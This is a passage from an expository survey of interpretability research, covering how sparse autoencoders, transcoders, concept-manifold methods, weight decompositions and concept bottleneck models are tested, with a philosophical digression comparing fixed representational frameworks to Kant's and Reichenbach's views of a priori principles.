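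Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. If a latent must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, it can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 to the feature. The dictionaries still scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing, although the variance explained fell to 0.69. So the defence explains how these dictionaries can do well, but it doesn't show that the tests are sound. A latent with a similarity of 0.6 to a feature is still 53 degrees away from it. If dictionaries with such limits score about as well as fully trained ones, a good score can't establish that the trained directions are accurate.

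Comparing training runs should reveal the problem. If latents from two soft-frozen runs were both aligned as closely as possible with the same feature, their similarity would be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the 0.7 that researchers usually require for a match.

A simpler explanation for the frozen decoder's good probing score is that probing depends on when latents are active, not on what they add to the reconstruction, and this dictionary had a trained encoder. The frozen encoder is a fairer comparison for that test, and it did worse. It still scored well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, partly because some of 73,728 random latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

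Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders. They recommend training all three handicapped versions alongside any new design and reporting how their scores differ from the new design's on each test.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a trained dictionary of 32,768 latents to detect changes in a model after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of desired answers. The shift was 15.9 standard deviations beyond the normal variation between training runs. A random dictionary with the same number of latents and similar sparsity detected it just as well, at 16.4. The trained dictionary was needed only to name the latents that had changed, and the comparison couldn't check whether those names were right.

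By contrast, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found tests that do separate trained dictionaries from bad ones. It measured how well latents matched concepts that people had already annotated in photographs. The scores dropped sharply for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, although another common measure rated the untrained autoencoder higher than the trained ones. These baselines are easier to beat than a soft-frozen dictionary, and the tests require a list of concepts in advance.

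### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

A latent can also describe a network's activations accurately without reflecting anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had another language model describe 100 latents from each autoencoder, then use each description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent.

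In many settings, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores were near chance only in a control that fed the trained network new random noise for each occurrence of a word. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer for small models than for large ones. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that description scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

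Much of the structure here probably comes from the text. Any particular word is rare, so text is already sparse, and a random network still carries information about which word it has received. A latent that detects "serendipitous" in such a network may accurately describe its activations. So this experiment shows that a readable latent may reflect the network's input rather than anything added by training, but it doesn't show that autoencoders invent features.

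Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks that the description scores did not reflect. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if those layers represented more abstract properties. In the random networks, latents mostly responded to one or a few words, even in later layers. Researchers who want evidence of learned features could therefore look for latents that respond to the same idea expressed in different words, as the Golden Gate Bridge latent does.

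### Do latents respond to everything their labels cover?

Researchers usually describe a latent by looking at texts that activate it, which can't reveal what it misses. A latent called "harmful requests" might respond to only some of them, and anyone who used it to detect such requests would overlook the rest.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests for such gaps in a public dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they collected 15 short texts that activated it, had a language model write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these also activated it. The language model saw the examples but no description of the latent, so a badly worded description couldn't cause a failure.

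Of the 1,347 latents with description scores of at least 0.9, all but 82 (about 6%) responded to more than half of the new texts. Of those 82, 23 responded to at most a fifth. People who compared the texts without knowing where they came from agreed that these were real misses. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it.

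The true rate of unreliable latents could be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out 79% of the latents they sampled. Some were too rare to supply 15 examples, and others stopped responding when the researchers shortened the texts. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, which absorption could explain.

Labels can also be too narrow. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated some of Anthropic's experiments with public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. One latent for coffee behaved much as they had hoped. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and when they turned it up, the model named coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita. But a latent in a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When they suppressed it and gave the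 model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

In the funeral example, intervening on the direction affected whether the model wrote a word beginning with "coff", but the label was wrong because the direction had little to do with coffee. Ronge and colleagues found a similar problem with a latent labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, which also responded to exposure in photography. They chose their examples by hand, so they can't say how common such mistakes are. They also found that steering (turning a latent up or down to influence the output) depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context.

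*SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predictions about clinical trials, provides evidence in favour of trained latents. It scored latents on passages written to match the name of a different latent, where a specific latent should stay off. Neurons and random directions still reached 36–66% accuracy on these mismatched passages, compared with 2–4% for autoencoder latents. Sparsity alone would explain some of this difference. The random directions had no sparsity requirement and were active on about half of all tokens, whereas Korznikov and colleagues kept their random dictionaries as sparse as the trained ones.

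### Information that the network uses

In the second half of the 2010s, researchers used classifiers to find a great deal of grammatical and other information in language models' activations. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the presence of this information still needs careful interpretation. A network can contain information that no later layer uses, so a latent that predicts sentiment perfectly may play no part in how the network classifies sentiment.

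Intervening on a latent is the obvious way to find out, but researchers have to isolate the change they want to make. If they replace an activation with an edited reconstruction, they also delete whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, and the loss may change the output by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference that the edit makes. To change the strength of latent *i* from *f*ᵢ to *f*ᵢ′, one uses

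**x**′ = **x** + (*f*ᵢ′ − *f*ᵢ)**d**ᵢ

which leaves the reconstruction error in place. Researchers should also make changes of the same size in other directions, since a large enough push in almost any direction could disrupt the network.

A clean edit can still give the wrong idea of how the network works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues, which can be illustrated with a made-up case. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for texts about Paris and −1 for texts about Rome, but no later layer uses it. A second coordinate does affect later layers, moving the answer towards Paris when it is positive and towards Rome when it is negative. But this second coordinate is zero on every normal input, and the network gets its answer in another way.

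A researcher now tests the diagonal direction (1, 1). It looks promising, because activations for Paris and Rome extend along it in opposite ways. She takes a Paris activation, (1, 0), and replaces its component along the diagonal, (0.5, 0.5), with that of a Rome activation, (−0.5, −0.5). The result is

(1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, −0.5) = (0, −1)

The second coordinate is now negative, which moves the answer towards Rome. The edit causes this change through a route the network never used before, so the direction has no causal role in how the network normally answers.

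The opposite mistake is also possible. If a network computes the same thing in two places, removing one may change nothing even though the network normally uses both, as with the two sides of the mouse's motor-planning area.

The same distinction limits what the Golden Gate Bridge experiment can show. When researchers held the latent far above its normal maximum, the direction influenced what Claude wrote about. The experiment did not test what the latent does at normal strength when someone mentions the bridge in passing.

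Some interventions fail because researchers choose the wrong latents. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that a standard autoencoder, trained from scratch on a model that handles images and text, found no latents that causally affected spatial reasoning. But all the top candidates were active on every test question, so the ranking couldn't separate latents for spatial relations from latents that are always active. Better latents could have been elsewhere in the dictionary. The study's own method did find effective directions, and the study removed randomly chosen directions from the same layers as a control.

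### Following a chain of steps

Evidence about a causal role is more convincing when researchers predict a whole pattern of effects. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known example, a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer, or it could have derived it in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital.

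Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses sparse latents to predict what a layer's neurons will output, rather than to rebuild the activation it receives. Theirs had 30 million latents across all the layers, and each latent could contribute to several later layers. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls the model with the transcoder in place of the neurons a replacement model. The researchers added a correction for whatever the transcoder missed on this prompt and drew a graph of how strongly each latent influenced the others.

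In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas. These and the latents for "capital" together activated others that made "Austin" more likely. The graph described the replacement model, so the researchers then tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. They had already named the latents and sorted them into groups, and they suppressed a group by setting its latents to a negative multiple of their normal strength.

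| Change made in Haiku | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas latents | The Texas latents weaken, and Haiku names the capital of another state |
| Suppress the "capital" latents | The latents that promote naming a capital weaken, but the Texas latents hardly change |
| Suppress the latents that promote naming a capital | Haiku completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Suppress the Texas latents and activate California latents found with a prompt about Oakland | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

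This is good evidence that Haiku represents the state as a separate step. Random damage might have stopped it from answering "Austin", but would be very unlikely to make it name the capital of California instead. The interventions also had no effect where the graph implied they should have none.

The swap experiments are weaker evidence for the individual latents. Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of latents they had assembled by hand, and a different dictionary could divide the same part of the activation space differently and produce the same changes. To show that the dictionary itself mattered, one would want to compare the swap with a simpler one, such as adding the average difference between activations for California and Texas.

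The same researchers found signs of planning in a rhyming couplet. After a first line that ended in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Changing these latents at the line break changed which word Haiku was likely to end the second line with, while the same change at other positions had no effect. They found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

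Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published successful cases. They also acknowledge that some of their checks were bound to succeed. Their interventions held activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on latents before that layer had to match the graph. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence because these were not guaranteed in this way.

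A replacement model can also produce the right outputs by the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical model whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps and still matched the model's behaviour. The sparsity penalty can encourage this, because having a latent contribute directly to a late layer avoids the penalty for an intermediate latent. The researchers' forum post about this work reports preliminary evidence that different types of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits in real language models too.

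If this bias affected the Dallas example, it would tend to hide the Texas step rather than create it, so the objection does little to weaken the finding that Haiku goes through Texas. But Lindsey and colleagues also reported a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin alongside the two-step route, and a bias towards short circuits could have produced or exaggerated that shortcut in the graph.

Testing many links reduces the risk of relying on a few good examples. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced circuits in the image generator FLUX.1 and noted that a graph can be internally consistent and still predict the original model badly. The researchers therefore removed single latents from the original generator and compared the effects with those the graph had predicted. The agreement was similar to that found in an earlier study of a language model. The researchers set out to explain 86 latents, which they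 had chosen as case studies, but they did not select which influences on those latents to test.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

If autoencoders find the directions a network uses, those directions should be useful for detecting concepts and steering the network, but they have done poorly in several comparisons. Chanin cites a study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which classifiers built on latents did worse than classifiers trained on activations, including when data were scarce or some labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues found that steering with latents worked less well than prompting the model. A team at Google DeepMind got similarly poor results on a safety-related detection task and lowered the priority of its work on sparse autoencoders.

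The choice of comparison can change the result. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite positive results for Gemma from tests that compared latents with the activation on the last token only. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary classifier combine activations from the whole text, much of the latents' apparent advantage disappeared.

One of the largest gaps is in making Llama 3.1 answer in a chosen language. A simple method averages the activations for texts in that language, subtracts the average for other texts, and adds the difference to the model's activations. This scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the same procedure with autoencoder latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap.

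It is unclear how much we can learn about recovery from such results. The simpler methods have an advantage because they use labelled examples of the concept being tested. Still, if the network had one direction for French and the autoencoder had found it, steering with that latent should work about as well as the simpler methods. Repeated failures therefore suggest that latents often don't match the concepts people want to detect or control. But the simpler methods may not find the network's own directions either. An average difference between French and English texts includes everything that tends to differ between them, such as place names, and a classifier can rely on information the network doesn't use.

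Comparisons on known concepts also leave untested how well autoencoders can suggest concepts that nobody had thought to label.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) tries to improve steering by learning latents only from the part of the activations that matters for the model's predictions. The paper tests this by turning helpful and unhelpful latents up and down and comparing the resulting answers with the originals. Turning up a helpful latent should produce the better answer more than half the time, but with a standard TopK autoencoder it did so only 26% of the time. ScopeSAE was the only design whose results went the expected way in all four conditions. This may be because the usual reconstruction loss rewards an autoencoder for keeping information that has little effect on the predictions, while ScopeSAE's training excludes it.

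## What if concepts are not stored as single directions?

If a network stores a concept as a curve, a sparse autoencoder can still reconstruct the activations, but it needs several latents, none of which represents the whole concept. Researchers have found such curves in language models. Some researchers respond by interpreting latents in groups, and others start from something other than directions in activation space.

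### The days of the week

The linear representation hypothesis, the usual assumption behind sparse autoencoders, is that every representation in a language model lies along a line and that the model's state is a sparse sum of these representations. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues dispute only the claim about lines. Their best-known example is the days of the week, which GPT-2 small arranges in a circle.

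One direction isn't enough to represent the days of the week as a cycle. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78), so both have the value 0.62 along the first axis. Tilting the axis slightly would give each day a different value, but Tuesday's value would still be closer to Sunday's than to Monday's.

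The directions for French and legal text also span a plane, but each has a meaning on its own because a text can be French without being legal. On the circle, the squares of the two coordinates always add up to 1, and a first coordinate of 0.62 could mean either Tuesday or Sunday until we know the second.

Engels and colleagues also checked whether models use the circle for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday. When they moved a model's internal state along the circle, the model's answer changed predictably.

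A sparse autoencoder can describe the seven points in several ways. Because strengths can't be negative, it needs at least three directions to reach every point on the circle (ignoring the constant offset). If three directions are 120 degrees apart and one points at Monday, Tuesday has strengths of 1.07 and 0.90 on two of them, and the total strength averages 1.64 over the week. With seven latents, one pointing at each day, the total is always 1. Both dictionaries rebuild every day exactly, so the sparsity penalty favours one latent per day. Someone reading that dictionary would find seven separate features, and would have to compare their directions to discover that Sunday is next to Monday.

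### Capturing a shape or tiling it

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for more of these shapes, which they call manifolds, in Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote prompts that differed in one respect, such as the temperature in "Today it's 60 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and recorded the activations at one layer. The days again formed a circle, years formed a helix, and colours formed a bowl-shaped surface.

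The interventions are better evidence than the curve itself, because any network that responds smoothly to numbers would probably trace some curve for prompts that differ in only one number. The researchers moved an activation in small steps from the average for one temperature range to the average for the next, and the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "warm" changed smoothly. The route matters because a straight line from Monday to Thursday on our circle passes within 0.22 of the centre, where there is no day. A route through Tuesday and Wednesday stays at least 0.90 from the centre. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with a single latent often fails because it pushes the activation off the shape.

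They describe an activation as a sum of positions on a few shapes:

**x** = *f*₁(*m*₁) + *f*₂(*m*₂) + …

Here *m*₁ is a position on the first shape, such as Tuesday on the circle, and *f*₁ gives the vector for that position. If every shape is a straight ray, the formula reduces to the ordinary sum of directions.

An autoencoder captures a shape, in the paper's sense, if one small group of latents can reconstruct every point on it to within a chosen error. The group can have at most as many latents as there are dimensions in the smallest flat space containing the shape, so a circle allows two. Otherwise the autoencoder tiles the shape, using different latents for different parts. Tiling ranges from shattering, where the latents hardly overlap, to dilution, where they overlap but no small group covers the whole shape.

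| Regime | How it might look for the days of the week | Which latents are active together |
|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | A few latents serve as axes for the whole circle | The same ones for every day |
| Shattering | Each day has its own latent | Almost none |
| Dilution | Many latents each cover a few neighbouring days | Different mixtures for different days |

The researchers prove that a dictionary can capture a shape if it contains *k* directions that span the shape's *k*-dimensional space, rebuilds the shape accurately, and has coherence μ below 1/(2*k* − 1). For a circle, μ must be below 1/3, so every pair of directions in the dictionary must be between about 70 and 110 degrees apart. Trained dictionaries often contain nearly opposite directions, so many would fail this condition, though they might still capture the circle. The theorem also assumes an ideal encoder in place of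 the trained one.

To see what training does, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points on four of the shapes. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents and varied the number active from 3 to 25. Compact capture was best with about 4 active latents, but the latents sorted most clearly into one group per shape when 8 to 16 were active. The shapes need 2.6 dimensions each on average, so four need about 10, which fits the range of 8 to 16 better than it fits 4.

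For Llama, they trained five types of autoencoder, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. On average, these diluted the shapes, using many more latents to cover each one than it had dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, becoming active once every ten years, and others responded to the decade. On the temperature curve, one latent at the cold end was labelled "Cold weather and its effects", and another responded to extreme heat.

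Different types of autoencoder divided up the days differently. TopK latents separated them by angle, while latents trained with the ordinary sparsity penalty separated them with straight cuts, as Hindupur and colleagues' account of the two designs suggests. SpaDE measures distance from learned points. If an activation is the sum of a day and a temperature, each of those points has to stand for a combination, such as a hot Tuesday, so no set of points represents the days alone.

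### Recovering the shape from groups of latents

A defender of sparse autoencoders can reply that a group of latents still contains the shape. Engels and colleagues found their circle by grouping latents with similar directions and rebuilding activations using one group at a time, as one of them explains in a comment on the forum post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* (2026) reports that latents from a cross-layer transcoder produced a cleaner circle in Gemma-2-2b than the raw activations did.

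Similar directions are not always a good guide to which latents belong together. Two latents that serve as axes of a plane may be perpendicular, and latents for opposite sides of a circle point away from each other. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents are active on the same inputs, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. If *s*ᵢ is 1 when latent *i* is active and −1 when it isn't, the probability of a pattern of activity is proportional to

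exp(Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ + Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ)

The *h*'s account for how often each latent is active. After accounting for all the other latents, *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if latents *i* and *j* tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other. A strongly negative value can also indicate that two latents share a shape, since latents for different days exclude each other.

The researchers tested this on the top three latents for each of three shapes: colours, days and temperatures. The *J* values clearly separated the three groups, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent is active when another is, but similarity of direction did not. When the researchers applied the method to a whole dictionary, they also found a shape they hadn't looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

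Curved shapes might also explain why separate training runs learn different latents. A rotated set of directions can describe a full circle just as well as the original set, as with the features confined to a plane in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data. Bhalla and colleagues found that different autoencoders' latents matched poorly overall but described particular shapes in very similar ways. This agreement is weaker evidence about the latents than it seems, because any autoencoder that rebuilds the activations accurately has to preserve the shapes in them.

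This reply implies that a single latent is the wrong unit for these concepts. The label "Tuesday" can correctly describe when a latent is active without showing where Tuesday falls in the week. Researchers also have to decide which latents belong together, and different measures give different groups. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping "a workaround, not a solution". Goodfire, the company behind much of the study, says in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* that it is developing designs meant to find curved shapes directly.

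The claim that concepts combine by addition has held up better than the claim that each is stored as a single direction. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained a second network to predict what an autoencoder for OpenLLaMA-3B had missed. This network could use pairs of latents, so "surprise" might contribute something different alongside "birthday" than alongside "diagnosis". It reduced the error by about 23%, but 95.5% of the correction came from simple sums and 4.5% from pairs.

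### Does everything a network knows have its own feature?

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, raised doubts in 2024 that would remain even if every feature were a straight line. He thinks researchers have good evidence for the weak hypothesis that networks represent many things as directions, but not for the strong hypothesis that they represent everything this way. Many researchers also assume that people can understand each direction's meaning in isolation. Together with the strong hypothesis, this implies that a long enough list of features would fully describe what a network does. Some researchers have hoped to make a model safe by checking such a list for dangerous features, but this would not be enough if the list were incomplete.

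The first problem Smith raises is that nobody knows what belongs on the list. "Dog" and "greyhound" both seem simple, but it isn't clear whether a network should have a feature for each. A network may also need quantities that don't correspond to anything in its input or output. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times has to keep count, but nobody could identify the counter by collecting texts that activate it. Smith thinks a direction's meaning depends on how the network uses it, and that this may change with the context.

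He also draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something tacitly, through what it is disposed to do, without storing it as a separate item. A chess program might always move its knights correctly without containing a statement of the rule. AlphaZero might choose one move over another because its search through later positions rated that move higher. The program must register the choice somewhere, but it doesn't have to represent the reason for it.

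AlphaZero's designers wrote that search as a separate procedure around the network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model. So the example shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but not that language models have much of it. But his point about explanation doesn't depend on the example. Someone who finds a direction for Arabic text still doesn't know how the network recognises Arabic, since the direction could depend on the alphabet alone or on grammar as well.

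### Meaning as a web of relations

Holists about meaning think that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) defends the view that language models suggest a holist picture of meaning. These models place words with similar meanings close together. Two models can have quite different axes and still give a word the same nearest neighbours, and Grindrod takes this network of neighbours to be what the models represent.

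Sparse autoencoders suggest a rival picture, in which "king" is made up of features such as male, royal and leader. Adding these features together rebuilds the word's activation, but Grindrod argues that this doesn't show they are parts of its meaning. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. We could reuse many of the columns to build other words, but we would learn nothing from them about what the words mean.

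Grindrod also looked at what latents respond to. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael says he goes to sea "whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth". In a dictionary by Bricken and colleagues, four latents contribute noticeably to "growing". They respond to forms of "grow", to "-ing" endings, to words that predict "me" or "myself", and to verbs about the body. The latent for "grow" already captures most of the word's meaning, so the dictionary hasn't broken that meaning down into anything simpler. A random sample from Gemma-2-2b included latents for salt, air conditioning and pilots' credentials, which don't seem like basic ingredients of meaning. Grindrod concludes that latents belong in the web alongside words and are not more basic than them.

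This is a good argument against treating current latents as the elements of meaning, but better dictionaries might contain elements that current ones lack. Holism also needs a measure of closeness. Suppose one word is at (0, 0) and two others are at (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). The word at (1, 0) is nearer to the first, but if we double every first coordinate, it moves to (2, 0) and the other word becomes nearer. Grindrod proposes relying on the neighbours that appear across different models.

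Grindrod also worries that there might be infinitely many features, because another direction always lies between any two. He replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, though he allows exceptions for words such as "tall", which come in degrees. The points between cold and warm on Llama's temperature curve are also meaningful, and the curves suggest that there may be many more exceptions.

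### Dividing up the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up a network's weights instead of its activations. A weight matrix *W* turns an activation **x** into *W***x**. They write the matrix as a sum

*W* = **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + … + Δ

in which each piece measures how far **x** extends along its **v** and adds that multiple of its **u** to the output. Δ is whatever the pieces leave out.

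As with activations, many different sets of pieces add up to exactly the same total, so Bushnaq and colleagues look for a set from which the network needs only a few pieces on any one input. They also require that removing any combination of the unneeded pieces, fully or partly, makes no difference. During training, they search for the combinations of removals that do the most damage.

This requirement rules out the kind of tiling that autoencoders tend to produce. Suppose the days of the week lie in a plane, *W* copies every point in that plane unchanged, and a proposed decomposition of *W* has seven pieces, each of which copies one day. With only Tuesday's piece switched on, Tuesday comes out right. With all seven on, it comes out 3.5 times too large, because the other pieces respond to it too. Two pieces, each copying along one axis of the plane, would together copy every day correctly.

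The researchers decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 working pieces, of which it needed 205 per token on average. In a separate test, they varied the number of available pieces eightfold, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of working latents in transcoders grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

The pieces still describe the model imperfectly. When the model used only the pieces that the method judged necessary, it predicted text no better than it had after about 12% of its training. A longer search also found combinations of pieces judged unnecessary whose removal drastically changed the output.

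Bushnaq and colleagues say their method makes fewer assumptions than others, because every combination of pieces is a possible setting of the original network. This is an advantage over using a transcoder, which is a different kind of network and may compute things differently. Nobody has to assume that a weight matrix is linear, because it is linear by construction. But they do assume that the network is modular, meaning that it doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. They also require the pieces to be simple, and acknowledge that they have no principled measure of simplicity.

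The method also produces different decompositions from different random seeds. The closest matches between runs had an average similarity of 0.48 for the **u**'s and 0.52 for the **v**'s, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. The researchers suspect that many decompositions may be equally faithful to the network.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) narrows the choice by tying each piece to the activation features it reads or writes, so the method again depends on a decomposition of the activations. The paper applies it to a larger model, Qwen-3-8B.

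### What became of Kant's fixed geometry

Kant thought we know a priori that space is Euclidean, so that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. In Einstein's general theory of relativity, gravity is the curvature of space-time, and Euclid's geometry holds only approximately. Kant held that geometry concerns the form in which we perceive things, not the twelve categories, so relativity doesn't directly refute the categories. But it does raise the question of whether a framework must be permanent to play the role Kant gave it.

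In 1920, the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued that Kant had used "a priori" in two senses. Kant's principles were supposed to be unrevisable, and they were also supposed to be constitutive, meaning that they help define what counts as an object of knowledge. Reichenbach thought such principles could be revised but were still constitutive. For example, a surveyor who wants to know whether the angles between three mountain peaks add up to 180 degrees first has to decide what counts as a straight line, perhaps the path of a ray of light. Her measurements can't establish what counts as straight, because they all rely on that decision.

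*Reichenbach's Transcendental Probability* (2013) describes how Reichenbach thought experience could correct a principle that we need in order to have that experience. He called the method gradual extension. The old principles are approximately right, so scientists can use them to reach more accurate ones. For example, astronomers can design a telescope with Euclidean geometry and then use the telescope to test Einstein's theory, because Euclidean geometry and the geometry of Einstein's theory hardly differ over the length of a telescope. Reichenbach stayed closer to Kant than this might suggest, since his method still relied on an a priori principle about probability.

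The American philosopher Michael Friedman later developed this relativised a priori in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001). His main example is Einstein's principle of equivalence, which treats the effects of gravity and inertia as the same, so that a freely falling body follows the straightest possible path. Without it, Friedman wrote, Einstein's geometry would be "an empty mathematical formalism with no empirical application at all". *Kant, Schlick and Friedman on Space, Time and Gravity* (2018) disputes this example using theories of massive gravity, in which the particle that carries gravity has mass. These theories, it argues, cast doubt on the principle's special role and on whether relativity refuted Kant as clearly as people thought.

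Even if Friedman chose the wrong example, researchers could still presuppose a framework and later replace it. While they work within it, they blame mismatches on their instruments or on errors in the details. If the mismatches persist and someone proposes a wider framework, they can reinterpret their earlier findings and use them to test the new framework.

The discovery that a model represents the days of the week in a circle fits this pattern. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders often blame poor reconstruction on a small dictionary or bad training, not on the assumption that each feature is a single direction. Yet Engels and colleagues used an autoencoder's latents to find the circle, which no single direction can represent. Bhalla and colleagues propose describing activations as a sum of shapes, which includes the sum of directions as a special case, much as Euclidean geometry still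 holds approximately in small regions of curved space.

However, the linear form is less fundamental to interpretability than Friedman thought the principle of equivalence was to relativity. Bhalla and colleagues could see that the days of the week form a circle by plotting Llama's activations, without an autoencoder.

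## Can a basis be built into a network instead of found in it?

Designers can build or retrain a network to compute in terms they have chosen. The network then has to use those terms to get from any input to its answer, so nobody has to check afterwards whether its activations fit them. This comes closer than any fitted dictionary to Kant's claim that the categories help make objects of experience possible. But networks can encode extra information in the chosen terms, and we can learn little about how other networks work from one that works well under this constraint.

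### Predicting through a list of concepts

Koh and colleagues introduced the best-known design of this kind in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The first part of the network gives an image a score between 0 and 1 for each concept on a list written by people. The second part predicts the answer from those scores alone. One model graded arthritis in knee x-rays, and another identified birds from 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Koh and colleagues found that these models were about as accurate as ordinary networks.

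The network computes its answer only from the concept scores, so a user can change the answer by correcting a score. If the network misses a bone spur, a radiologist can set that score to 1, and the second part recalculates the grade. The list of concepts also limits which differences can affect the answer, because the network has to give two birds the same name if their scores are exactly the same.

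However, the scores can carry more information than their labels suggest. Suppose two species have black wings, and the first part scores "black wings" at 0.99 for one and 0.81 for the other. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, but the second part can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage.

Whether it happens depends partly on the training method. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three methods. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels, which are all 0 or 1, so it never learns to use small differences between scores. In sequential training, it learns from the first part's scores. In joint training, both parts learn together, so training can also adjust the scores to make the answer easier to predict.

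Leakage can make a label misleading. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that has to recognise whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, since the extra information helps the network predict. The paper tests for leakage by training one simple classifier on the true concept values and another on the network's scores. If the second does better, the scores must contain information besides the concepts.

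One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1, as in the "hard" models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that this reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. Training could still favour a wrong "yes" for one concept if that answer helped identify the species.

A network can also predict concepts correctly from the wrong evidence. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) points out that in the bird data, every training photograph of a species has the same attribute labels. A network could therefore recognise the species and then report its usual wing colour, even if the wings were out of sight. The paper also examined which parts of an image influenced each concept score. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026),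 the earlier paper found that a network can predict a concept accurately even when it uses information that doesn't belong to that concept.

A low leakage score also doesn't prove that a network uses its concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposed measuring leakage as how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than the concept's true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this measure to four designs, with one training run each. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052, two designs with richer concept representations scored about twice as much, and an energy-based design scored 0.002. But the energy-based design predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so leaked information in the concepts could not have helped it.

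### When the list is too short

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary, because a list of concepts nearly always leaves out something the task requires. He gave bird classifiers only 22 attributes. Twenty-two yes-or-no attributes have more than four million combinations, but they can separate only species that differ in those attributes. An independently trained model with little or no leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid model, which had 500 unlabelled activations as well as the 22 concepts, identified 73.3%.

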